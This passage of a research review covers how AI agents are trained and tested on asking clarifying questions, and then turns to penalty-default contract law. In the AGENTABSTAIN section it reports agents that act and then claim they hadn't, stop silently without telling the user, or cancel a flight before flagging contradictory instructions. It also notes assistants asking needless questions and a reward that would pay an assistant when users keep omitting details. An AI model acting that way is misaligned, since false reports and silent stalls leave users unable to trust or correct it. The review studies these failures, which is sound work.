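The results for the 1,952 financial queries show what each reward contributes. The answer score again measures matching words, with a maximum of 1.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted to choose between asking and answering | 0.481 | 32.9% | 41.0% |
| Trained on example conversations only | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
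| Also rewarded for correct answers | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Also rewarded for answers and informative questions | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Also rewarded for answers and deciding when to ask | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| CIGAsk, with all three rewards | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

The ambiguity bonus contributed most to getting the model to ask questions, while the question reward mainly made those questions more useful. Without the bonus, the model also failed more often when it tried to ask, for example by writing a question and then answering it itself.

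CIGAsk still asked for clarification on 26% of the clear queries. Because only 16% of the queries in this dataset are ambiguous, it would ask about roughly 270 ambiguous queries and 430 clear ones, so about three in five of the users it interrupted would have had nothing to clarify. These unnecessary questions may have more to do with the model than the method. When Li and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B in the same way, it asked for clarification on 81% of the ambiguous queries and only 3% of the clear ones, with an answer score of 0.774.

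The method also worked when they retrained Qwen on other data. On open questions with several possible meanings, the retrained model gave exactly the right answer 51% of the time, compared with 11% for the version trained only on examples. On two sets of general knowledge questions it hadn't trained on, it asked a question less than 10% of the time and answered about as well as the original model.

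Freezing the copy that scores the questions seems to matter a lot. When the model in training scored its own questions, it asked about only 23% of the ambiguous financial queries, and its answer score fell to 0.607. Li and colleagues attribute this to the reward shifting as the model changed. They ran each configuration only once, though, so some of these differences could be luck.

The main doubt is whether the results would hold with human users, who are less reliable than GPT-4o. When GPT-4o played the user, its replies always reflected a definite intention and answered what the model asked. When a much smaller model played the user during training, its replies often contradicted the user's intention, and the trained model then asked clarifying questions about only 46% of the ambiguous queries. CIGAsk also needs someone to label the training queries as ambiguous or clear, and a query that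 looks clear to an annotator may not be clear to an office manager.

The researchers' claim that prompting isn't enough is convincing for the small models they tested (3 to 9 billion parameters), but it may not hold for larger ones. The agents in the SWE-Clar software study relied only on instructions to clarify before coding, and the two that were also tested without access to the client did much better when they could ask questions.

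### Questions for agents that use tools

CIGAsk rewards a question for making one answer more likely. An agent that changes a customer's flight has no single answer to predict, so Deng and colleagues reward questions that make the user's whole goal easier to predict. They train a small, separate model, called a clarifier, to watch the agent and, after each action, either ask the user a question or stay silent.

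The reward is how much a question and its reply raise the average log-probability of the word fragments in a written statement of the user's goal. Asking nothing gets a reward of zero, and a needless question can get a negative reward because irrelevant text may make the goal harder to predict. The method therefore doesn't need labels for ambiguity. After 200 training steps, the average reward was about 0.15, so a typical exchange made each fragment of the goal about 16% more likely on average.

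The clarifier raised the average success rate of five agents from 23.6% to 27.3% while asking 1.2 questions per task. It was trained only on shop tasks but helped more with airline tasks, where success rose from 24.5% to 29.9%. A larger clarifier without this training asked more than twice as many questions and slightly lowered the success rate. There were only 50 airline tasks, so for any one agent a gain of a few points means only two or three more successful tasks.

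The researchers also tried rewarding questions that another language model judged to be good. With one of the agents, the success rate fell to 13.2%, compared with 15.4% when no questions were asked, which suggests that a question can look sensible without helping the agent that has to act on the reply.

That agent succeeded on 17.8% of tasks with the trained clarifier and 18% when it received the user's full intentions at the start. Asking therefore recovered nearly all the benefit of full information, but that benefit was small. A penalty default that got users to write perfect instructions would have raised the agent's success rate by less than three percentage points, because it failed most tasks even when it knew exactly what the user wanted.

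### Questions people can answer

Insurers used to ask customers questions that the customers had no way of answering, such as whether an old house had ever had subsidence. Coding agents do something similar when they ask the person who reported a bug how the software works internally. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a model called CLARITI to ask for information that is useful and that the user is likely to have.

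To find out what is useful, they took 500 bug reports and feature requests and made several versions of each with different kinds of detail missing. They gave a coding agent 700 of these versions and looked at which omissions were most closely associated with failure. Missing error messages came first, though the estimates overlapped too much for a firm ranking. CLARITI then earned rewards for four qualities of its questions:

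- The report doesn't already contain the answer.
- The questions differ from one another and from those it asks about other reports.
- The user can answer, which the researchers approximated by checking whether the answer appeared in the original, complete report.
- The questions concern the kinds of detail most closely associated with success.

The final reward is the average of the four scores, but the model has to pass the checks in order. If too many questions ask for something already in the report, the set fails and earns nothing from the later checks. The order matters because pointless questions are often easy to answer. Without this order, a model could read that a program had stopped with exit code 1, ask for the exit code, and get credit because the user could answer it.

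The researchers tested CLARITI on 250 incomplete reports, with the same coding agent doing the work each time and GPT-5 playing the user.

| Who asked the questions | Tasks solved | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| CLARITI without the reward for answerable questions | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, with the complete report | 41.6% | 0 |

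CLARITI and GPT-5 differed by only three tasks, so they did about equally well. But CLARITI asked roughly two fewer questions per task, and it closed three-quarters of the performance gap between incomplete and complete reports. About 26% of its questions concerned error messages and other signs of failure, compared with 10% of GPT-5's.

Without the reward for answerable questions, asking was barely better than not asking. Vijayvargiya and colleagues think that questions nobody can answer do harm by cluttering what the agent has to read. Even with the full version of CLARITI, the complete report contained the answers to only about 37% of the questions it asked. A real user might know more than they wrote in the report, or might have forgotten some of it. Still, a user who can answer only one of three questions may not want to read three more.

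### What the rewards leave out

The rewards for CIGAsk, the clarifier and CLARITI all come from the current task, and Matsnev's prompt has no reward. None of these methods rewards a better instruction next time, and neither do the earlier methods as Li and colleagues describe them. Simulating the later turns of a conversation takes more of the future into account, but only up to the end of that conversation.

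Suppose a manager orders paper every month without saying how many boxes. Using the earlier figures, answering a question takes 2 units of effort and including the number takes 1. If an assistant asks every month, the manager spends 24 units over a year. Another assistant asks the first time and adds, "If you include the number, I can order straight away." If the manager then does so, the year's total is 13. A reward based only on the first order gives both assistants the same score.

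Using these rewards over a longer period could even make instructions worse. In the worked example, a good question about an ambiguous query earns 1.51, while a correct answer to a clear query earns at most 1. This does no harm in CIGAsk's training, because the queries come from a fixed dataset that the model can't influence. But if a developer added up the same reward over months of work for one manager, the assistant would earn more when the manager kept leaving things out, so it would have no reason to mention that including the number saves time. The clarifier's reward has the same flaw, because the clarifier gains nothing by asking when an instruction is complete.

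To reward an assistant for getting managers to write better instructions, a developer would need a simulated manager who gives a series of orders, remembers what happened with earlier ones, and dislikes both writing instructions and answering questions. The developer would penalize the assistant for mistakes and for the manager's effort over the whole series, with no bonus for asking. The simulated manager would also have to learn from questions and refusals about as quickly as real managers do. Otherwise, the assistant would learn when to ask or refuse based on how the simulated manager responds, which would differ from how real managers respond.

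## Testing whether a model asks when it should

A developer who has trained or prompted an assistant to ask questions still has to check whether it asks at the right times. Counting its questions is a poor way to check. Suppose a test contains 100 orders for paper, and only 50 state the number of boxes. When the assistant has to guess the number, it is right 40% of the time.

| Assistant | Questions on incomplete orders | Questions on complete orders | Total questions | Correct orders |
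|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Asks for the number when it is missing | 50 | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Asks for the number on a random half of orders | 25 | 25 | 50 | 85 |
| Asks for the address when the number is missing | 50 | 0 | 50 | 70 |
| Always asks for the number | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |

Three of these assistants ask 50 questions each, but they get 100, 85 and 70 orders right. The assistant that asks about the address picks the right orders to ask about, but its questions don't improve its results. The one that always asks gets every order right, so anyone who checked only the results would miss that it asks 50 managers unnecessary questions.

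A sound test gives the assistant each task twice, once with all the information it needs and once with some missing. It also penalizes needless questions and checks the final result. Most of the main tests from 2026 do only part of this.

### Removing details from long tasks

*LHAW* also uses its method for removing information to create a test with 285 incomplete tasks. The tasks come from three existing benchmarks: TheAgentCompany (office work at a simulated company), SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) and MCP-Atlas (jobs that need various online tools).

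The researchers ran agents on each incomplete task to see how much the missing information mattered. They call a gap outcome-critical if every run fails, divergent if some runs succeed but the outcomes vary, and benign if the agents reliably work out what is missing. Running the agents is more useful than having someone judge whether an instruction looks incomplete, because an agent doesn't need to ask about a benign gap, however bare the instruction is.

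GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each raised their success rate on the MCP-Atlas tasks by 32 percentage points when they could question a simulated user. GPT-5.2 went from 42% to 74% and Sonnet from 39% to 71%, counting a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. But Sonnet gained more than twice as much per question, because it asked in 73% of its runs, compared with 97% for GPT-5.2, and asked fewer questions in those runs.

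Models that asked less often sometimes did worse. On the software repairs, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of its runs and its score rose from 69% to 91%, while Sonnet asked in 11% and its score stayed at 79%.

The agents also responded to hints about how busy the user was. Sonnet asked 266 questions when told that the user was waiting to help, and 124 when told that the user was a busy executive. Its average score for partial progress rose by 25.6 points with the waiting user and 16.7 with the executive. So a developer can use one sentence to change how often a model asks, and a test result depends on what the instructions imply about the user's time.

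When the researchers removed a detail, replacing it with vague words such as "the file" could make the task harder for agents to handle than deleting it, because the vague wording often led them to a confident wrong assumption.

### Gaps that appear only during the work

An agent may have to start a task before it can tell that something is missing. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on this problem with 150 software tasks and 150 database queries, which have 1,131 gaps, nearly four per task. One query is for the number of "quick pit stops" but doesn't specify how short a quick stop is.

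A language model plays the human colleague. If the agent asks about one of the listed gaps, it supplies the missing detail. Otherwise it replies only "irrelevant question". The researchers kept only tasks that agents almost never solved without asking and that at least one model could usually solve when given all the details.

The score for questions, Ask-F1, combines two measures. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that concern a real gap, and recall is the share of the gaps that its questions resolve:

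Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays low if either is low. Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which each resolve a different gap. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. But the formula doesn't penalise an agent for asking about the same gap repeatedly, since every repeat still counts as relevant.

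The table shows the share of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts, first with all the details and then when it had to ask for them.

| Model | Database, full details | Database, must ask | Ask-F1 | Software, full details | Software, must ask | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 22.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 32.1% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 35.6% |
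| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 44.5% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 57.5% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 29.9% |

When the models had to ask, Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most software tasks, but its questions scored the lowest. If a test reported only one of these measures, the ranking of the models would depend on which one.

In early June 2026, a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, led the leaderboard on Scale AI's *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page with 27.7% of all tasks solved, compared with 24.3% for Opus 4.6. Each figure has a margin of error of more than five points, so the two models could be equally good.

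These success rates are low partly because an agent has to resolve every gap in a task to pass. If it resolved each gap 80% of the time, independently of the others, it would resolve all four in a typical task only 41% of the time. A real colleague would probably also give a more helpful reply than "irrelevant question".

The researchers also gave Opus 4.6 only the written request for each database query, with no access to the database. It could still ask questions, but its recall fell from 61% to 11%. In the SWE-Clar study, agents did better when they asked everything before coding, but the two results are compatible because Trinh and colleagues deliberately chose gaps that were hard to see at the start. People required to specify everything in advance would probably miss many of these gaps too.

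### Pairs of tasks

Every task in HiL-Bench has something missing when the agent has to decide whether to ask, so the test can't show whether an agent avoids asking when its instructions are complete. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with 263 pairs of tasks. The two versions in each pair differ in a single respect, such as a detail missing from the instruction or a tool that fails partway through, and the agent should carry out one and hold back on the other.

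An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random can expect at most 25%. Of the 17 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 59.5%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4% and GPT-5.5 scored 52.5%.

Two of the eight kinds of problem in the test resemble an unclear instruction. When a detail was missing, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 69% of the pairs right, GPT-5.5 got 61% and Opus 4.7 got 55%. When the requested action was ambiguous, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each got 33% right and Opus 4.7 got 50%.

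Across all models, agents correctly handled 81% of the tasks they should have carried out and held back on 59% of those they shouldn't have. Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at holding back (79.0%) than at acting (76.5%). Agents were no more careful when an action would change something than when they only had to write a report.

The ways in which agents failed to hold back matter for choosing a fallback:

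- In 19.7% of runs, the agent went ahead without objecting.
- In 17.8%, it left the action undone but didn't explain that it had stopped or ask for anything.
- In 2.6%, it acted and then claimed that it hadn't.

Stopping silently is a poor fallback, since the principal may not know the agent is waiting. False claims are rarer but worse. Some agents also noticed a problem too late to prevent harm. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

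The test has a significant weakness for the purposes of a penalty default. Liu and colleagues count a refusal and a clarifying question as equally correct, but the two burden the principal differently and may have different effects on the next instruction.

### How quickly an agent gets the answers

An agent may find all the missing details but take too many exchanges to do it. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) measures this using three incomplete versions of each of 750 programming problems. One version omits the goal, another omits technical requirements, and the third replaces a precise term with a vague one. A scripted user answers the agent's questions.

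The best of the 11 agents, GPT5-Coder, recovered 95% of the missing requirements, averaging 1.5 exchanges for each. Claude Opus 4.1 recovered 93%, averaging 1.9 exchanges. Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen3-Coder both recovered about 64%, but Qwen2.5-Coder averaged 2.4 exchanges and Qwen3-Coder 1.6. According to Li and colleagues, GPT5-Coder tends to put several questions into one message, while Qwen2.5-Coder asks one, waits for the reply, and only then identifies what else it needs.

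The average number of exchanges can be as misleading as a count of questions, because it ignores any requirement that an agent never clarifies. An agent that gives up early can therefore look efficient. Aider-GPT5 had one of the lowest averages, at 1.6, but recovered only 40% of the requirements. To correct for this, the researchers add a combined score in which a requirement earns 1 point if clarified in the first exchange, 0.63 in the second, 0.5 in the third, and nothing if never clarified. Dividing the total points by the number of missing requirements gives GPT5-Coder about 0.72 and Aider-GPT5 about 0.29.

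Vague terms caused the most trouble, as they sometimes did in *LHAW*. They included "clean up", the phrase that made it unclear what to do with 250 old documents in the shared folder. When GPT-4o couldn't ask questions, it wrote correct programs for 6.7% of the requests with vague terms and about 10% of each of the other two kinds. With clarified requests, it succeeded 89% of the time.

But every request in the test was incomplete, and the instructions encouraged agents to ask for clarification. The results therefore show how well an agent asks when it already expects information to be missing. An agent that asked needless questions about clear requests could still do well.

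### Agents that don't notice the gap

An agent that fails to ask may have noticed a gap in the request and decided to guess, or it may have missed the gap. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases for deep research agents, which search for sources and write long reports. In coding tests such as Ambig-SWE, which gives agents underspecified software tasks, a program can often check whether the result works. A research report has no such check, so a wrong guess is easier to miss.

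The researchers edited questions to remove limits on time, place or population, replace technical terms with general ones, and remove preferences about the answer. They then sorted each response by whether the agent asked for clarification, stated an assumption and went ahead, or gave no sign of noticing that anything was missing. The table covers 499 questions from one of their three datasets, with all of these changes made.

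| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Didn't notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |

The results depended on the questions. On another dataset, DR Tulu stated an assumption 51% of the time, though it still almost never asked.

Answer scores fell by 26% to 65%, depending on the agent and the dataset, but citations stayed about as accurate. For example, one question was about a drug for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When the question left out the operation, DR Tulu wrote mainly about bleeding in the lungs. A reader who checks such a report's sources may find that they support its claims and still not realise that it answers a different question.

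Responses that stated an assumption usually lost more quality than those in which the agent noticed no gap. The agents may have noticed the gaps that were hardest to fill, so this doesn't show that stating assumptions makes answers worse. The scoring also gives no credit for letting the user see and correct the guess.

### How long a question stays useful

An agent can ask a good question too late. It might spend 30 steps building a report for the wrong quarter before it asks whether the user meant the calendar year or the company's financial year. To measure the effect of delay, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, took 84 of the incomplete tasks from *LHAW* and supplied the missing detail at fixed points in each run, whether or not the agent would have asked for it.

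The table gives the average success rates on the MCP-Atlas tasks, again allowing three attempts.

| When the agent received the detail | Goal was missing | Source of the data was missing |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

Information about the goal was nearly as useful at 10% as at the start, but had lost most of its value by 30%. The researchers conclude that information about data sources stays useful until about halfway. But the advantage at that point is only three percentage points, and the averages come from small samples, so the evidence is weak.

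Their summary also goes too far in claiming that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. On the software repairs, agents missing a constraint succeeded 56% of the time if they never received it, 81% if they received it 10% of the way through, and still 68% if they received it 90% of the way through. An agent that learns of a spending limit late may still be able to remove something from the order, whereas one that learns the goal late may have to start again.

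Gulati and colleagues also let three models decide when to ask, in 100 sessions each on office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. If the timing results carry over to these tasks, most questions about the goal came too late to help much. This is a reason to have people state the goal before work begins, which they can usually do even if they can't foresee every detail.

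The same three models had asked much more often in *LHAW*, at rates of 87% for GPT-5.2, 79% for Sonnet and 32% for Gemini, although both studies used tasks from TheAgentCompany. The studies used different selections of tasks, and their setups may have differed in other ways. A model doesn't have one fixed rate of asking that a developer can rely on.

### Questions and interruptions in real use

Records of real work show whether people and agents behave as they do in tests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on a sample of 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also asked more often than users interrupted it.

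New users interrupted Claude Code in about 5% of turns (a turn is the work between one user message and the next), while more experienced users interrupted it in about 9%. The experienced users also let it run without approving each action in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for new users. Anthropic suggests that people move from checking every step to stepping in when something goes wrong.

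Only some of Claude Code's pauses concerned unclear instructions. It stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to collect test results or other diagnostic information in 21%, and to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13%. When users interrupted it, their most common reason (32%) was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Some of those interruptions may have supplied information that the agent should have asked for.

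These figures don't show whether the agent asked at the right moments. Anthropic acknowledges that some questions may have been unnecessary and that features of the product may have affected the results. Claude classified the reasons itself, and the data come from one company's product.

The figures also don't show whether people learned to write clearer instructions. Experienced users interrupted more often, whereas clearer instructions might have led them to interrupt less. But they also approved fewer steps in advance and may have attempted harder tasks, so their instructions could have improved anyway.

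### What a simulated user leaves out

The user in most of these tests, like the client in SWE-Clar, has the answer and replies at once, so the tests probably overstate how much asking helps.

None of these tests measures the central claim for penalty defaults, that people specify more next time. Each instruction is fixed before the agent starts, so nothing the agent does can improve the next one. The busy executive in *LHAW* is only a sentence in the agent's instructions and can't write a fuller request to avoid another interruption. Even a perfectly realistic user wouldn't fix this if the user forgot everything between tasks.

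The nearest evidence comes from a study that Wen and colleagues used to choose which details to remove. For two weeks, three junior researchers asked DR Tulu questions from their own work and reworded any question that got an unsatisfactory answer. In 176 of 203 pairs of first and final versions, the final version contained new information, most often about the question's scope. So a bad answer can prompt people to supply what they left out. But Wen and colleagues had asked the researchers to keep revising, and improving one question doesn't mean they wrote the next one more fully.

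The models in these results are also a little old. The newest, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, came before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, the two highest scorers in SWE-Clar. Newer models may ask better questions, but better models alone would not show how people respond to those questions.

### An experiment on the next instruction

To measure that response, researchers would have to follow the same people through a series of instructions. They could recruit 900 office workers to order paper once a week for 12 weeks. Each week, participants would read enough about the office's stock and plans to work out how many boxes it needed. The answer would usually be 20, but in some weeks a conference or a full storeroom would change it. The researchers would know which orders were right without having told anyone to mention a number.

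They would randomly assign each participant to one of five assistants.

| Assistant | Notice beforehand | Response to a missing number |
|---|---|---|
| Silent guess | None | Orders 20 boxes |
| Question | None | Asks how many |
| Announced guess | "20 boxes unless you say otherwise" | Orders 20 boxes |
| Unannounced refusal | None | Declines until the number is added |
| Announced refusal | "No number, no order" | Declines until the number is added |

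The main measure would be the share of first messages in the last four weeks that included the number. If questions make people careless, this share should be lower with the assistant that asks than with the one that guesses silently. Comparing the two refusal conditions would show how much of any effect comes from the notice and how much from experience.

Suppose 40% of people included the number with the assistant that asks and 55% did so with the announced refusal. With one order per person, the researchers would need about 175 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, so five groups of 180 would be enough.

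The researchers could also use the results to estimate *k*, the share of managers who know and follow the rule. In the earlier example of 100 orders, *k* determined whether asking or the announced guess was cheaper. For the announced guess, the researchers should look only at the weeks when the office needed something other than 20 boxes, because saying nothing is the right choice in the other weeks.

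Participants would have to bear some of the consequences of a wrong order or a delay. People who are paid by the hour might not mind waiting for a question, so the researchers could offer a bonus for correct orders and let people leave as soon as they finished. The researchers should also record how long each person spent writing, answering and resubmitting, because a rule that produced complete instructions by doubling the work would not be worthwhile.

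In week 13, the test could have everyone order lunch for a meeting through an assistant that asks about anything missing. If people who had learned to state the number of boxes also stated the number of guests, they would have learned something general about writing instructions from the rule. If they didn't, an office would need a separate rule for each kind of request. A second test could use a small software project, where some gaps appear only after work has begun and people can't just learn to supply the same missing detail each time.

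A trial in real offices would be more convincing, but it should assign each office a single assistant, because colleagues would tell each other the rules. It would also need to count people who stopped using the assistant. If those who kept forgetting the number gave up and phoned the stationer, the remaining instructions would look more complete even though nobody had learned to write better ones.

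## When the principal will not or cannot answer

The office workers in such a trial would know how many boxes to order and would lose nothing by saying so. In ordinary work, people sometimes know the answer but don't want to share it, and sometimes they are willing to answer but don't yet know what they want. Pressing harder can backfire in both cases, because someone with a reason to hide the truth may give a false answer, and someone with no settled preference may invent one.

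### A carrier that can set its own price

In the standard account of *Hadley v. Baxendale*, a shipper with a lot at stake tells the carrier so, pays somewhat more and gets more careful service. Johnston points out that this account assumes identical carriers with no control over their prices. Such a carrier uses what it learns only to decide how much care to take. A carrier with some control over its price can also use the information to work out how much the shipper would pay.

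If a carrier like that makes each shipper a single take-it-or-leave-it offer and can't tell who values delivery most, it charges everyone the same price. Shippers who would have paid far more keep the difference. A shipper who reveals a large potential loss gives this up, because the carrier can then offer full cover at a price equal to the delivery's full value to that shipper. The shipper does better by staying silent and bearing the risk.

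The carrier has its own reason to avoid the subject. To sell extra cover, it has to suggest that delays are likely, which might lose it the whole contract. If it persuades the shipper that delays are rare, the extra cover looks like a waste of money.

Shippers with little at stake don't have this problem. If the default is full liability at a high price, they can threaten to go elsewhere unless they get a cheaper contract with less cover. They may well mean it, and by agreeing the carrier gains a customer it would have lost. A high-value shipper can't make a similar threat under limited liability, since anyone willing to buy the expensive contract would also have accepted the cheap one. Johnston therefore leans towards a default of broad liability, under which the low-value shippers have to speak up. His argument is weaker when the carrier can take extra care, because the high-value shipper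 then gets something in return for disclosing.

Johnston also surveyed hundreds of court cases spanning about 120 years and found few in which the injured party claimed to have warned the other side of unusually large losses. He calls the survey informal and inconclusive. It probably undercounts warnings, because a shipper who had negotiated clear cover in advance would have less reason to sue.

### Silence in a competitive market

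Adler showed that a high-value shipper may stay silent even when competition prevents carriers from exploiting what they learn. He drops the standard assumption that a failed delivery always causes a loss. In his example, a failed delivery gives a low-value shipper a 60% chance of losing $100 and a high-value shipper a 90% chance of losing $200. If the law caps compensation at $100, the high-value shipper is more likely to claim it. When both pay the same price, low-value shippers therefore subsidise the high-value one, which gives it a reason not to reveal itself.

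To see how this affects disclosure, suppose ordinary handling costs $5 and fails 10% of the time, while careful handling costs $12 and fails 5% of the time. Suppose also that prices equal costs, high-value shippers are rare, and disclosing takes no effort. The price of ordinary handling is then about $11, which is $5 for the handling plus $6 for expected claims (10% of the $60 a low-value shipper can expect to claim after a failure).

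A high-value shipper that stays silent pays this $11. A failed delivery costs it $180 on average, of which it recovers $90, so a 10% chance of failure adds an expected $9, for a total of $20. If it discloses, it pays $12 for careful handling and $9 (5% of $180) for full cover, for a total of $21, so it saves $1 by saying nothing. But counting the full expected loss, ordinary handling of its parcel costs $23, compared with $21 for careful handling, and the other customers pay the $3 that the silent shipper doesn't.

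| Loss from a failed delivery | Cost to a silent high-value shipper | Cost if it discloses |
|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of $100 for low-value shippers, 90% chance of $200 for high-value ones | $20 | $21 |
| Certain loss of $100 for low-value shippers, $200 for high-value ones | $25 | $22 |

The second row follows the standard account. Everyone would claim the full $100, so there would be no subsidy to lose, and the high-value shipper would speak up.

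The subsidy also depends on what the other high-value shippers do. At the prices in the first row, disclosing starts to pay once they make up more than a third of the customers paying the ordinary price. But each one who discloses lowers the average cost of serving the remaining customers, so the ordinary price falls and the other high-value shippers have more reason to stay silent. Adler concludes that lawmakers would need detailed information about everyone's possible losses to predict who will disclose, and even then might not be able to. He still accepts that a penalty default is sometimes the best rule.

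Adler considers paying every victim a fixed sum equal to the average low-value loss. In the example, each shipper would get $60 after a failed delivery. Silence would then cost a high-value shipper $23, so it would disclose. But a shipper unharmed by a late delivery would also collect $60, which gives people a reason to invent or exaggerate complaints.

### Why raising a subject can arouse suspicion

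A person can reveal something about themselves by proposing a new term. *On the Stickiness of Default Rules* (Ben-Shahar and Pottow, 2006) gives the example of a clause that protects an athlete's pay after an injury. Athletes usually fear this risk more than teams do, so both sides could gain if the athlete accepted a lower salary in exchange for the clause.

But if such clauses are rare, a team may infer that an athlete who asks for one gets injured easily, and demand a larger pay cut than the clause is worth. Athletes who foresee this don't ask. *任意規定や雇用慣行の在り方が労働契約に与える影響* (坂井, 2009), a Japanese review of the article, explains that the reverse can also happen. If the clause is customary, an athlete who offers to drop it may seem unusually healthy, or seem to be planning not to try very hard. The athlete can't control which conclusion the team draws, so the usual term may survive even when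 both sides would prefer another.

A harsher default doesn't solve this problem, because it makes silence more expensive without making it any safer to speak.

### Withholding information from an AI

A manager ordering paper has nothing to hide from an assistant, but people may withhold information if it is private or if they aren't sure whose interests the assistant serves.

Suppose an employee who has medical treatment every Tuesday morning uses the company's assistant to book a business trip, and their supervisor can read the assistant's records. If the employee writes "no flights on Tuesday morning", the supervisor may wonder why. The employee doesn't have to raise the subject if the assistant asks everyone "Are there any times you can't travel?" Their answer still reveals when they're unavailable, but it looks routine, and the assistant doesn't need to know the reason.

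Distrust is harder to deal with. Suppose a travel company's assistant asks a customer for their maximum budget. The customer would pay $900 but hopes to pay $600, and suspects that an honest answer will produce a fare of $890. Johnston's high-value shipper is in the same position. If the assistant refuses to search without a figure, the customer can type $600 and never see a $650 flight they would gladly have taken. The rule has then produced a complete but false instruction, which the assistant has no reason to question. It would be better to show the available fares without asking for a maximum, or to have an assistant that doesn't work for the seller ask for it.

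Johnston's preference for broad liability suggests another remedy, which is to put the burden of speaking on people with nothing to hide. An assistant could treat every file as confidential unless its owner says otherwise. The owner of a public brochure can easily say that it is public, whereas the opposite default would make people point out the files they least want others to notice. The drawback is that some harmless files stay restricted until somebody asks for them.

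Adler's subsidy could also appear inside a company. Suppose every department pays the same fee for each job the assistant does, and the fee covers the cost of fixing mistakes. A department with messy records knows its jobs go wrong more often. If it would have to pay for extra checks after admitting this, it has a reason to keep quiet, and the other departments pay part of the cost of its mistakes. The company could remove that reason by paying for the checks from a central budget.

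### When a team hasn't agreed

A contract can have a gap because the parties disagree, even when neither is hiding anything. Parties who can't settle a point sometimes write that it is "to be agreed upon" and go ahead with the rest of the deal. Ben-Shahar (2004), in *'Agreeing to Disagree'*, argues that penalty defaults don't suit these gaps. The parties have already discussed the point, and each has kept the right to reject the other's terms. Any definite default, harsh or reasonable, would take that right away.

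One of Ben-Shahar's examples is a lease that leaves out the rent, where a reasonable rent is anywhere from $3,000 to $5,000 a month. A majoritarian default might be $4,000. A penalty default against a landlord who drafted the lease would be $3,000. Ben-Shahar would instead let either side enforce the lease on the reasonable terms most favourable to the other, so the tenant could enforce it at $5,000 and the landlord at $3,000. Neither side could then escape the deal because of one open point or be forced to accept a compromise it had refused.

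Ben-Shahar finds that courts occasionally do this. In *Ontario Downs Co. v. Lauppe* (1961), a landowner had agreed to sell 16 acres of a 450-acre property for $50,000, but the parties hadn't settled which 16 acres. When the landowner backed out, the court let the buyer enforce the contract for whichever plot the landowner chose, rather than cancelling the sale or picking a reasonable plot itself.

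An assistant that works for a whole team could use the same rule. Suppose marketing and finance have agreed to hold a conference in June, but marketing wants to spend $30,000 on it and finance only $20,000. If marketing asks the assistant to book now, the assistant can spend up to $20,000. If finance asks, because it wants to secure the date before prices rise, the assistant can spend up to $30,000. Either department can get the conference booked by accepting the other's budget, so the assistant doesn't have to impose a compromise of $25,000 on both.

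Finance could abuse this rule by claiming that it never wanted to spend more than $5,000, so the assistant should rely on what each department said before anybody asked the assistant to book. The rule also works only if the departments agree on the main point. If finance doesn't want a conference at all, no budget will satisfy it, and somebody with authority over both departments has to decide.

### Preferences that people form while answering

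Everyone discussed so far knows what they want. But psychologists have found that people often form a preference only when a question requires one, and that incidental features of the question can influence what they prefer. Psychologists call such preferences constructed.

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) demonstrated this in *Coherent Arbitrariness*. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. For each product, the students first said whether they would buy it for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. Some students would actually buy a product at a price that depended on their answers.

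Students in the top fifth by those digits offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, compared with $16 in the bottom fifth, even though the digits have nothing to do with its value. Yet nearly all the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball. They seemed to have a fairly clear idea of which product was better but only a vague idea of what either was worth, so an arbitrary number could raise or lower all their prices together.

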